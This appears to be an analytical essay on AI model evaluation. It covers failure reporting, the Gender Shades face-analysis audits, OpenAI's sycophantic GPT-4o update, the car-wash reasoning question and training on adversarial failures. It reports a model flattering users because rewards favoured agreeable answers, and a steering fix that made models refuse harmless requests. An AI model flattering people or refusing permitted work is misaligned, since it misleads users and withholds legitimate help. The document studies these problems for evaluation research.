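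Papers with negative conclusions tested models about as far behind the frontier as papers with positive ones did, so critics of AI don't seem to be choosing weak models on purpose. But the lag matters more for negative conclusions, because a newer model can probably do what an older one could and may no longer have the same failures. Bowman adds that developers deliberately preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and try to get rid of failures.

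Faster peer review would help only a little. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, studied 1,845 publications that compared or tested language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. For 80.6% of the journal articles published after a successor's release (counting only those with usable dates), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

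*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a finding isn't obsolete just because the model tested is old. A study can still be an accurate record of what a system did in 2024, while a test from last month may mislead if it omits the settings. The problem is wording that implies something about present systems. Gringras and Salahshoor mostly agree, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun the tests on newer models, so their audit can't show how many of the reported failures have gone away.

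### What a failure report should state

Bowman suggests that anyone who describes a model's failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact model version, the test date, and whether the model could use tools or extended reasoning.

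These rules cover the model well but say less about how the evaluator found the failures. A reader needs at least the following:

- **The target model and the test date.** Readers need to know which models start at a disadvantage and how old the result is.
- **The number of different candidates tried.** Without it, readers can't tell a common weakness from a rare one.
- **The failure rate in the source pool, after checking the answer keys.** This is the closest thing in the report to an ordinary error rate. It is only as representative as the pool.
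- **A human score on the same items.** It should come from people who didn't help to select them.
- **Results on current models.** These should include at least one model unrelated to the target, and a sample of the items that the target passed.

Suppose an evaluator writes 400 questions about drug doses in November 2026 and gives them to a model. The model consistently fails 60 of them (15%). Pharmacists check the answer key for all 400 questions and find six errors, all on questions the model failed. Other pharmacists then answer 96% of the remaining 54 correctly. A newer model from another company answers 70% of those 54 correctly, and 99% of the 340 questions that the first model passed.

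If the evaluator published only the 70%, the newer model would look dangerous to use for calculating doses. With the other figures, a reader can work out that the newer model answered about 95% of the 394 sound questions correctly, compared with 86% for the first model. A 5% error rate may still be far too high for a hospital, but the hospital can now judge the model by its results on the whole set of questions.

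## Whether developers fix failures that are made public

A hospital can use a good failure report even if the developer ignores it, but many researchers who publish failures also hope the developer will fix them. It is hard to tell whether publication leads to a fix, because models improve for many reasons, and an error that is gone a year later might have disappeared anyway.

### What would count as evidence

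The simplest way to check whether developers fix published failures is to measure a product's error rate, publish it, and later measure the new version in the same way. This can show that the product improved, but not why.

To find out whether publicity contributed, researchers can compare developers that the report named with developers that it didn't:

effect of publicity ≈ (drop in errors at named developers) − (drop in errors at unnamed developers)

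If the error rate falls from 30% to 10% at a company named in a published evaluation and from 30% to 20% at an unnamed one, general progress probably accounts for 10 points of the named company's drop and publicity for the other 10. This comparison requires measurements of both companies before and after publication. It may understate the effect of publicity, because unnamed companies can also learn of the published failures and fix their own.

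A retest should use items that the developer hasn't seen. Retesting on the published items can't distinguish a general repair, which also removes the error on new inputs of the same kind, from a patch that corrects only those items or near copies of them.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-documented case involves face analysis rather than language models. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classify photographed faces as male or female. On photographs of members of parliament, all three systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in February 2018 as Gender Shades. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding systems from Amazon and Kairos. They published the comparison in 2019 and a revised version in 2023.

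The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women).

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
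| Amazon (not in the first audit) | unknown | 8.7% | unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | unknown | 6.6% | unknown | 22.5 points |

At the three named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because they were already very low.

The audit probably contributed, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. IBM released its version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190, apparently counting from December 19, 2017, when the auditors privately sent the companies the results. If so, IBM's release came two weeks after the first article in The New York Times, and IBM had probably done most of the work before the press coverage began.

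The companies also couldn't have trained on the test photographs, because the auditors had not shared them with anyone. But IBM built a similar set from the published description. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on that set, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% on the original photographs. IBM really had improved its product, but it made the product look much better by counting only the cases in which the system was at least 99% confident.

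The retest has a smaller weakness too. It left out faces that a system failed to detect, so a new version that missed more of the difficult faces would have appeared more accurate.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak. Both had much larger gaps in August 2018 than Microsoft and Face++, but nobody had measured them in 2017, so Amazon might have improved as much as IBM from an even worse start, or not at all. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it's a poor example of a company that the publicity didn't reach.

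### The tasks that nobody had audited

The follow-up audit was the first to name Amazon. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon again in October 2019, along with Microsoft and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. It used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities and tested five tasks. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

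| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age (within eight years) | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name of the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Whether the person is smiling | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The gaps at Microsoft and Amazon had almost disappeared on gender, the audited task. Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap amounts to one photograph and Amazon's to two. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points a year earlier, and that figure partly makes up for the missing measurement in the first comparison. The two tests used different photographs, and the companies may have trained on pictures of these celebrities. Still, Clarifai's gap of 19 points suggests the new test wasn't simply too easy to reveal a difference.

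Both audited companies had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the audited task. That is plausible, but age had not been measured earlier, so those gaps may have shrunk too. Age is also much harder to judge than gender. Microsoft's overall accuracy was 74% on age and 99.9% on gender, and a system that is almost always right can't have a large gap. Clarifai's smaller gap on age doesn't mean its system was better, because it was right only 55% of the time. The results do show that fixing the gap on gender did not ensure equal performance on other tasks.

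The same caution applies to the wider industry. A later NIST study covered 189 face recognition algorithms from many companies. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Failures in language models can be fixed faster. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. No outside benchmark had exposed the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

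OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the model is trained to produce responses that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

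OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its fixed sets of test conversations gave good results but didn't measure sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results from users. Willison considered this the biggest mistake, since only the expert testers had noticed anything wrong.

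OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. The company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on the subject. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a launch.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI now publishes sycophancy results, but outsiders can't easily check whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch.

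A rollback only removes the latest change, so the restored model could still have been too agreeable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) provides better evidence of a repair. OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

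The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update. The use of real traffic also makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the test conversations. But OpenAI did all the measuring, and if the same grader scored both the training and test responses, the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever that grader penalises.

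OpenAI went on to test related problems. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an update on October 3 reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI reported that the update came with new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. It had mentioned over-reliance as a danger in May. OpenAI now also uses failure-selected tests of its own. According to its documentation for GPT-5.6, it built tests for prohibited content around cases that its existing models handled badly.

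Measurements from outside OpenAI are less encouraging, but also less reliable. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a page on a benchmark results site, lists sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o. With 100 items each, a 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But these aren't the model versions that OpenAI compared, and the test may define sycophancy differently. Researchers use the word for flattery, for giving up a correct answer under pressure, and for siding with the user in a personal dispute, and a developer could fix one of these without fixing the others. Skila AI's *Your AI Is a Yes-Man. The Benchmark That Proves It* describes a study in *Science* in which 11 chatbots from several companies affirmed users' positions 49% more often than people did.

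It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's improvement came from the bad publicity. According to the assessment *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic, which had no part in the April episode, reported sycophancy 70% to 85% lower in its Claude 4.5 models than in Claude Opus 4.1. The whole industry may already have been working on the problem, or Anthropic may have responded to the criticism of OpenAI. The speed of the rollback leaves little doubt that users' reactions caused it, but the evidence that bad publicity led to the later training is weaker.

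### The car-wash question

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away became famous in February 2026. Heejin Jo notes in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) that the original post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, published the much-quoted test of 53 models. Its article recommends adding context to prompts, which its product helps customers do. Opper therefore benefits if models look unreliable, although it published its data and anyone can repeat the test.

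Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, first asked each model once, and 11 answered correctly. Each model then answered ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. The success rate across these 530 runs was 20%, which would predict about 11 correct answers from one try per model, matching the first round. But a single try was a poor guide to which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar passed the first round and then failed all ten repeats. Its stated reason for the correct answer, "drive", was that walking burns calories, and producing food to supply them takes energy.

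Wunderlich also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 scored about the same, with seven correct answers out of ten. People had to pick one of two buttons without explaining their choice, and some probably answered carelessly. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every wrong answer to this question as proof that a model lacks common sense.

In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky said that the car wash question no longer worked because it was on Reddit and had "been learned." She gave no test results, and later tests contradict her.

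Christopher Horrocks asked chatbots a similar question through their ordinary consumer apps. In *The Carwash Test*, from March 2026, about half of nine systems failed. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) added 51 runs on May 3, of which 21 failed. Excluding the three model families new to the test, 14 of 41 runs failed, or 34%, which matches the rate in the 38 earlier runs. The mix of models and settings had changed, so the comparison doesn't track individual models, but it gives no sign of a widespread fix.

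Individual results changed in both directions. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update. Mistral's app gave correct answers in two of three modes in March, but in none after a change of model. Horrocks doesn't claim that DeepSeek fixed the model because of the test. The improvement may be due to chance, because each setting was run only once. A model that is right half the time will go from wrong to right in a quarter of such comparisons.

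### Telling a patch from a general repair

Rewording the question is much more informative than asking it again. An evaluator needs the original question, new questions with the same hidden requirement (such as one about having tyres fitted), and matched questions without that requirement, like those in CORE-100.

| What happened to a model that used to say "walk" | Original question | New questions of the same kind | Questions where walking is correct |
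|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Patch | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Overcorrection | Right | Right | Wrong |
| General repair | Right | Right | Right |

The evaluator should also test the old version of the model on all three sets, because a model can do better on new questions without having been repaired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the original question ten times out of ten in February. In July, Li and colleagues tested it on their CORE-100 scenarios, and it was right 69% of the time on those where an object has to be present. They used a version from September 2025, before the question became famous, so the higher score was not the result of a repair. The new scenarios were easier for it, perhaps partly because of the format.

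The same researchers' broader set of questions allows a fairer comparison of versions. When an object had to be present, GPT-5.2, which was already available when the question spread, was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These results show no sign of a general fix between the two versions, though OpenAI may have finished most of GPT-5.4's training before anyone posted the question.

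In the CORE-100 tests, the models were right only 46% of the time on average when someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these scenarios right. Opus had also passed all ten of Wunderlich's runs, so its good result in July wasn't a response to Wunderlich's test. Li and colleagues warn that training on discussions of the famous question may have raised some scores.

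*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of a related weakness. It uses 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and adds numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, noticed the problem and declined to go along in 54.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.2%. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept requests that had caused a strong model to fail. The modest rise from one version to the next is evidence of progress on unfamiliar questions, but no evidence links it to the publicity.

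The leading models of late 2026 are probably better at the kinds of tasks that earlier models publicly failed. Developers could hardly have achieved GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on Humanity's First Exam by patching the famous examples, since most of the questions are hidden. But general progress could explain the score, so the exam can't show whether developers worked harder on those tasks.

Developers don't always fix a well-known failure. Simon Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people often suspect developers of training for it. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dylan Castillo tested this by asking seven models to draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle. The models drew pelicans no better than the other animals and bicycles no better than the other vehicles. No model drew a pelican on a bicycle significantly better than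 its other drawings would predict.

### A remedy that works only on the famous question

Some researchers tried to fix the car-wash failure by changing the instructions instead of the model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when a prompt made it reason in set steps. When the same steps were part of the longer instructions for a real product, the success rate was 0% with one version and 30% with another. A developer who tested only the short prompt would have thought the problem was solved.

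Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task was feasible helped it avoid many more traps. But their test set has no ordinary requests, so they couldn't measure whether the instruction also makes the model object to feasible tasks. Li and colleagues did include such cases. They tried three general instructions on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model significantly better at telling when the hidden requirement applied, by about four percentage points. One instruction, to list the necessary conditions first, made GPT-5.4 slightly more likely to apply requirements that weren't there.

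### Conditions that favour a fix

Gender Shades named three competitors at once, so each could lose customers to the others if it did nothing. Raji and Buolamwini think this pressure mattered. It would explain why Face++ improved its system even though they found little public response from the company. They looked only at English-language sources, so they may have missed some. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions a day apart, which could be due to rivalry or coincidence.

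Press attention seems to have a limited effect on whether developers fix a failure. IBM had a new version ready soon after the first article, but many models still failed the car-wash question months after it had spread widely. Attention probably works best when the failure harms people or drives away customers, and the car-wash failure is unlikely to do either because very few users need advice on how to get to a car wash.

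The time and expense of a fix may matter more. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update within days because it still had the previous version. IBM and Microsoft emphasised better training data, which they could collect in months. On the car-wash question, most of the GPT models in Horrocks's test passed with extended reasoning on and failed with it off. OpenAI could therefore avoid many of these failures by making its models reason longer, but that would make every answer slower and more expensive.

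A fix is also easier when it doesn't conflict with the developer's other goals. The face analysis companies reduced their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points while closing the gaps between groups. Sycophancy is harder to fix because users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, so the company had to overrule a measure it normally trusted. Benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers create a similar conflict because they reward guessing.

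Companies also need a measure they can repeat. Raji and Buolamwini could run the same test on each new version, and OpenAI created a sycophancy score it could use in training. The car-wash question is the easiest of these to repeat, but it is also the easiest to patch because it is a single public question.

Three famous cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and they probably make developers look more responsive than they are. People write follow-up studies about failures that drew attention, and may never retest a failure that nobody fixed. Researchers could avoid this bias with an experiment in which they find 40 harmless failure modes in current models, publish 20 chosen at random, and keep the other 20 secret for a year. They could then test the next versions on new questions about all 40. If the published failures declined more than the secret ones, publicity would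 be the likely reason. The experiment would have to exclude dangerous failures, because developers should hear about those immediately.

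## Whether training on failures improves models

Once a developer decides to fix a failure, the obvious method is to collect examples of it, correct the answers and train the model on them. This can have three results, which are easy to confuse:

1. The model gets the same failures right.
2. It also does better on new failures of that kind.
3. It gets better in general, on tests that nobody built around its failures.

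A patch fixes only the failures the model was trained on, while a general repair also fixes similar failures it wasn't trained on. Even a general repair may leave the model no better, or somewhat worse, at everything else.

### A randomised experiment from 2021

Many researchers hoped that questions written to fool a model would also be good training data, because they would force the model to stop relying on shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool a newer model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. All groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay. The experiment took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions about 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

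To compare the questions as training data, the researchers built three sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. Two random questions from the same five went into the second, and two random questions from the ordinary group went into the third. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set, and did the same with the questions aimed at ELECTRA.

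They then tested the models on three adversarial datasets from the earlier "Beat the AI" project, in which other people had written questions to fool three models. They also used 12 datasets from varied sources, including news stories, school textbooks and biomedical papers. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the expected answer, averaged over each group of datasets.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Three adversarial sets | 12 other datasets |
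|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its score by 6 to 10 points on each adversarial test set. This is good evidence that such training helps with new failures of the same broad kind, since different people wrote the test questions to fool different models. But RoBERTa did worse on 11 of the 12 other datasets. The exception was DROP, where it gained almost 10 points, but DROP belongs with the adversarial sets because its questions were also written to fool a model.

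The other models gained less. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training BERT on the questions that had fooled it raised its score slightly on two of the adversarial sets and lowered it by 5 points on the third. On nine of the 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of them.

The last two rows of the table show that questions written to fool BERT were useful for training, but that discarding the ones that failed to fool it made the training set worse. Discarding them lowered RoBERTa's scores by almost 5 points on the other datasets and did not raise them on the adversarial ones.

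The content of the questions helps explain this. The researchers set aside 1,130 questions of each type for checking. Of these, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so few questions about dates fooled it, and a model trained only on the successful questions got little practice with dates.

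### Twenty rounds instead of one

One round of writing examples to fool a model might be too few. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 rounds on a smaller problem. Workers read one of ten passages from old books and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. In each round, three groups wrote 550 statements each: one without a model, one trying to fool a fixed model, and one trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels.

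For the test, eight experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages without using a model. The researchers dropped 21 that people found unclear, and individual crowd workers labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary statements were the best training data for the first four rounds, but their benefit then levelled off while the adversarial statements kept helping. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa reached 84.4% accuracy when trained on the statements aimed at the updated model. It made 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary statements, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for those. Training on the statements aimed at the fixed model gave an accuracy between these two, and all of the differences were statistically significant.

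Updating the target probably helped because old tricks stopped working. Workers fooled the fixed model at a fairly steady rate but fooled the updated one less often over time, and their statements became more complex and varied. The benefit carried over to ALBERT, a different model, but was smaller (85.8% against 83.1%). Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial statements better value because adding more ordinary statements eventually helped so little.

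### Whether the two experiments conflict

The two experiments measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether adversarial training data is better. The expert test in the 20-round study used new statements that nobody had selected for difficulty, so it measured more than whether the model had fixed known failures. But all the statements were about the ten passages in the training data, and the model had seen roughly 700 examples for each passage. In the question-answering experiment, the model saw about three questions per passage and was then tested on unfamiliar material.

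Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on unfamiliar material, using HANS and a large general test of the same task. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data scored about the same as one another and as the starting model. Adversarial data therefore did not improve general performance in either experiment, and in one it made performance worse.

The question-answering study also ran for only one round, which is most like the early rounds of the longer study, when ordinary data was ahead too. Another difference is that Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that passed the label check, including those that failed to fool the model. Their data therefore resembles the middle row of the table, which did much better than the bottom row. Twenty rounds of question writing might have turned the loss on the 12 datasets into a gain, but neither study tested this.

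Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and were trained for a single task. Today's large language models learn from far more text and can do many tasks before anyone trains them on their failures. Ordinary examples may therefore improve them less, and training on narrow ones may damage more of their existing abilities.

### Retraining on automatically found failures

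More recent studies have retrained language models on failures that programs collected. In their paper on ProbeLLM, which searches for failures by writing new questions, Huang and colleagues used its results to train two models. They mixed questions that a model had got wrong with some it had got right, so that training wouldn't make it worse at what it could already do. The model answered each question eight times, GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and the training rewarded the correct ones.

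On questions that ProbeLLM identified as difficult, accuracy rose as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly with more examples. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary questions from the five benchmarks that supplied the starting questions.

It is harder to tell whether this repair generalizes. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the difficult test questions came from failure modes they had left out of training. ProbeLLM writes many close variants of the same question, so a model could do well on the test by learning the answers to near copies of its questions during training.

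They suggest that larger training sets did worse because their many redundant failures pulled the model towards narrow patterns. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. When several sizes give similar results, one will also come out ahead by chance.

ProbeLLM's wrong reference answers are another possible cause. A wrong reference answer only lowers the score in a test, but in training it rewards the model for giving a wrong answer.

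### Retraining in repeated rounds

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that automates the whole cycle of diagnosing, retraining and testing small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a model's logs, sorts its failures by cause, writes new inputs to confirm each weakness, builds a training set and retrains the model. The system then tests the new version and either keeps it or goes back to the old one.

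In the paper's best-known result, performance on a task of sorting customers' requests into 30 types reportedly rose from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The 84.9% is the original model's score on all 2,999 requests. The 99.3% is the new model's score on only the 453 requests that the original got wrong, where the original's score was therefore zero. The system had also used corrected versions of these failures as training data. The result therefore shows that the model learned to handle the failures it was trained on, and is little evidence of how it handles new ones.

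The researchers also retested 198 requests that the model had previously got right, and it still handled 197 of them correctly. If that rate held for all 2,546 such requests, the retraining would have fixed 450 errors and caused about 13 new ones. That would be a large net improvement, provided the fixes also work on new requests.

Seven simulated deployments provide a better test, because Atreja and colleagues kept 30% of the logged items out of training. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, some of which they had corrupted with flaws such as typing errors and false premises. On 572 held-out problems, the model scored 56.6% before this training. Training on all the logged problems, even with corrected answers, gave 64.4%, and training on the data the agent selected gave 72.2%. But training on ordinary, uncorrupted problems gave 71.2%. The one-point difference between the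 last two results is about six problems, which could easily be luck. On the corrupted problems, the model trained on ordinary data did slightly better than the one trained on the agent's selection.

Most of the gain in that test therefore came from practice in mathematics, which ordinary problems provided just as well. The agent helped mainly by leaving out harmful examples.

Across their experiments, Atreja and colleagues found that performance usually improved over the first two to four rounds of retraining and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. After the success with customers' requests, for example, the system added 17 examples aimed at two of the three remaining errors. The score on the failures dropped from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system went back to the previous version.

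That drop is only about four requests, and some of the apparent decline in later rounds is probably due to chance. In another experiment, a model reached 72.6% on a science exam and then did worse in each of the next five rounds, scoring between 68.7% and 72.4%. Since 72.6% was the best of 11 results, chance probably raised it a little.

### How a model overfits to its failures

The earlier example of a model that places colder cities too far north shows how overfitting can happen. Suppose the colder of two cities is further north in 80% of ordinary questions. A model that always names the colder city gets 80% right and fails only on questions where the warmer city is further north.

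If a developer trains the model only on those failures, the model can answer all of them correctly by learning to name the warmer city. It would then score 100% on the failures and 20% on ordinary questions, because it would have replaced one shortcut with its opposite and still not learned anything about latitude. The developer couldn't detect this from the training set, where the new shortcut always works.

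Adding matched questions where the colder city is further north removes the incentive. If the training questions are split evenly between the two types, either shortcut scores only 50%, and the model has to use something else to do better. It might learn the latitudes, or memorise the answers if the set is small and training repeats it many times.

When Pioneer Agent added missed spam to the training data for a text-message spam filter, the filter began to flag more legitimate messages. The system then had to add legitimate messages that looked like spam, and it alternated between adding the two kinds of examples. In the end, adding 55 extra examples to about 4,500 ordinary ones removed most of the remaining errors.

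Overfitting is a bigger danger for a model that already makes few mistakes. If f is the share of items it fails, g the share of those failures that training fixes, and h the share of previously correct items that training breaks, its overall accuracy changes by

f × g − (1 − f) × h

If a model is right 95% of the time and training fixes 80% of its failures, its accuracy rises by 4 points. That gain is cancelled if the model now gets 4.2% of the items it used to get right wrong. For a model that starts at 99%, 0.8% is enough. Developers therefore need much more precise tests of old abilities as a model improves.

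### Damage close to the repair

If repairing a failure harms a model mainly on inputs that resemble that failure, a general benchmark may not detect the harm. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied this with harmful requests that models had answered but should have refused. They collected 400 such failures, 50 from each of eight open models.

They then tried to make four of the models refuse, using methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. For each original request, they tested 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings and translations, and 10 harmless requests that shared its form or some of its words. A successful repair would make the model refuse the harmful variants and keep answering the harmless requests.

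One method, CAST, raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 31% to 82%. It also raised the model's refusals of similar but harmless requests from about 3% to 29%. A developer who checked only MMLU, a collection of exam questions, would have missed this side effect, because the model's score fell by less than a tenth of a point. On a small Gemma model, CAST raised these wrong refusals from about 1% to 23% and lowered the MMLU score by half a point.

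A method called AlphaSteer had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B. The model refused only slightly more of the harmless neighbouring requests, but its MMLU score fell by 10 points. Developers therefore have to check both how a model handles neighbouring requests and its general ability.

These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so the figures don't measure the damage retraining would do. But the same test would work for retraining, and the risk is similar because a model can learn to refuse anything that resembles its training examples. Canesse and colleagues used an automatic classifier to recognise refusals. It agreed with people 92.6% of the time and missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, so the true number of wrong refusals may be a little higher.

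### Safeguards during training

The most common safeguard is to mix failures with other data. Pioneer Agent aims for 40% to 60% correct examples, including corrected failures, and 25% to 35% similar inputs with different correct answers. When the model has already been fine-tuned, the remaining 10% to 20% comes from its earlier training data. Pioneer Agent also starts each round from the original base model, so a bad training set in one round doesn't affect the next version.

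Mixing existing questions into the training data helps, but training on failures can still lead to lower scores on other datasets than training on ordinary new questions. Kaushik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on each of their new sets together with 23,100 existing questions. This raised its average on the 12 other datasets in all three cases, to 47.7% with ordinary new questions, 47.0% with all the attempts to fool BERT, and 42.2% with only the successful ones.

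Another safeguard is to retest old abilities and reject any version that loses too many of them. Pioneer Agent allows at most two new errors on a sample of items that the model used to get right. It also retests the model on the previous round's evaluation set, to check that fixing new failures hasn't brought back earlier ones.

A limit of two errors is less strict than it sounds if the sample is small. With 198 items, a version that broke 1.5% of the cases the model used to get right would still pass about 40% of the time. If the model handles a million requests a day, such a version could make thousands of new errors daily. The sample should also include cases similar to the repaired failure, because a random sample will contain few of them.

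A developer can test how far a model's learning extends by holding whole failure modes out of training. For example, a developer that has found ten failure modes could train the model on examples of seven and test it on new examples of all ten. Improvement on the seven would be evidence that the repairs generalize to new examples of those modes. If the model also improved on the other three, it would have learned something broader. The held-out modes have to be substantially different from the trained ones, however. Pink tomatoes and pink clocks, for instance, would be too similar.

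### Using failures for both training and testing

Developers want to train on the same failures that evaluators want to use as tests. Training on an item might improve the model, but evaluators can then no longer use that item to test whether the model would have solved it without seeing the answer. The same applies to near copies of the item, and to any failure that an evaluator publishes and a developer later includes in training data, deliberately or not.

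The simplest solution is to split the set of failures before training. If gains level off at around 200 examples, as they did with ProbeLLM, a developer with 500 failures can train on 200 and keep 300 for testing. All variants of one question should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test will mostly measure memorization.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable if a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, because the best score is partly luck. The developer should make that choice with one part of the held-out items and save another part for a single final test.

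Alternatively, people or programs can look for new failures after the training. This takes more work but avoids testing on old questions and their near copies. For a fair comparison, both the old and the new model should answer every new candidate question, including those that turn out to be easy. If the new model fails fewer of them and does at least as well on ordinary questions, the training has probably done more than fix the particular failures it targeted.
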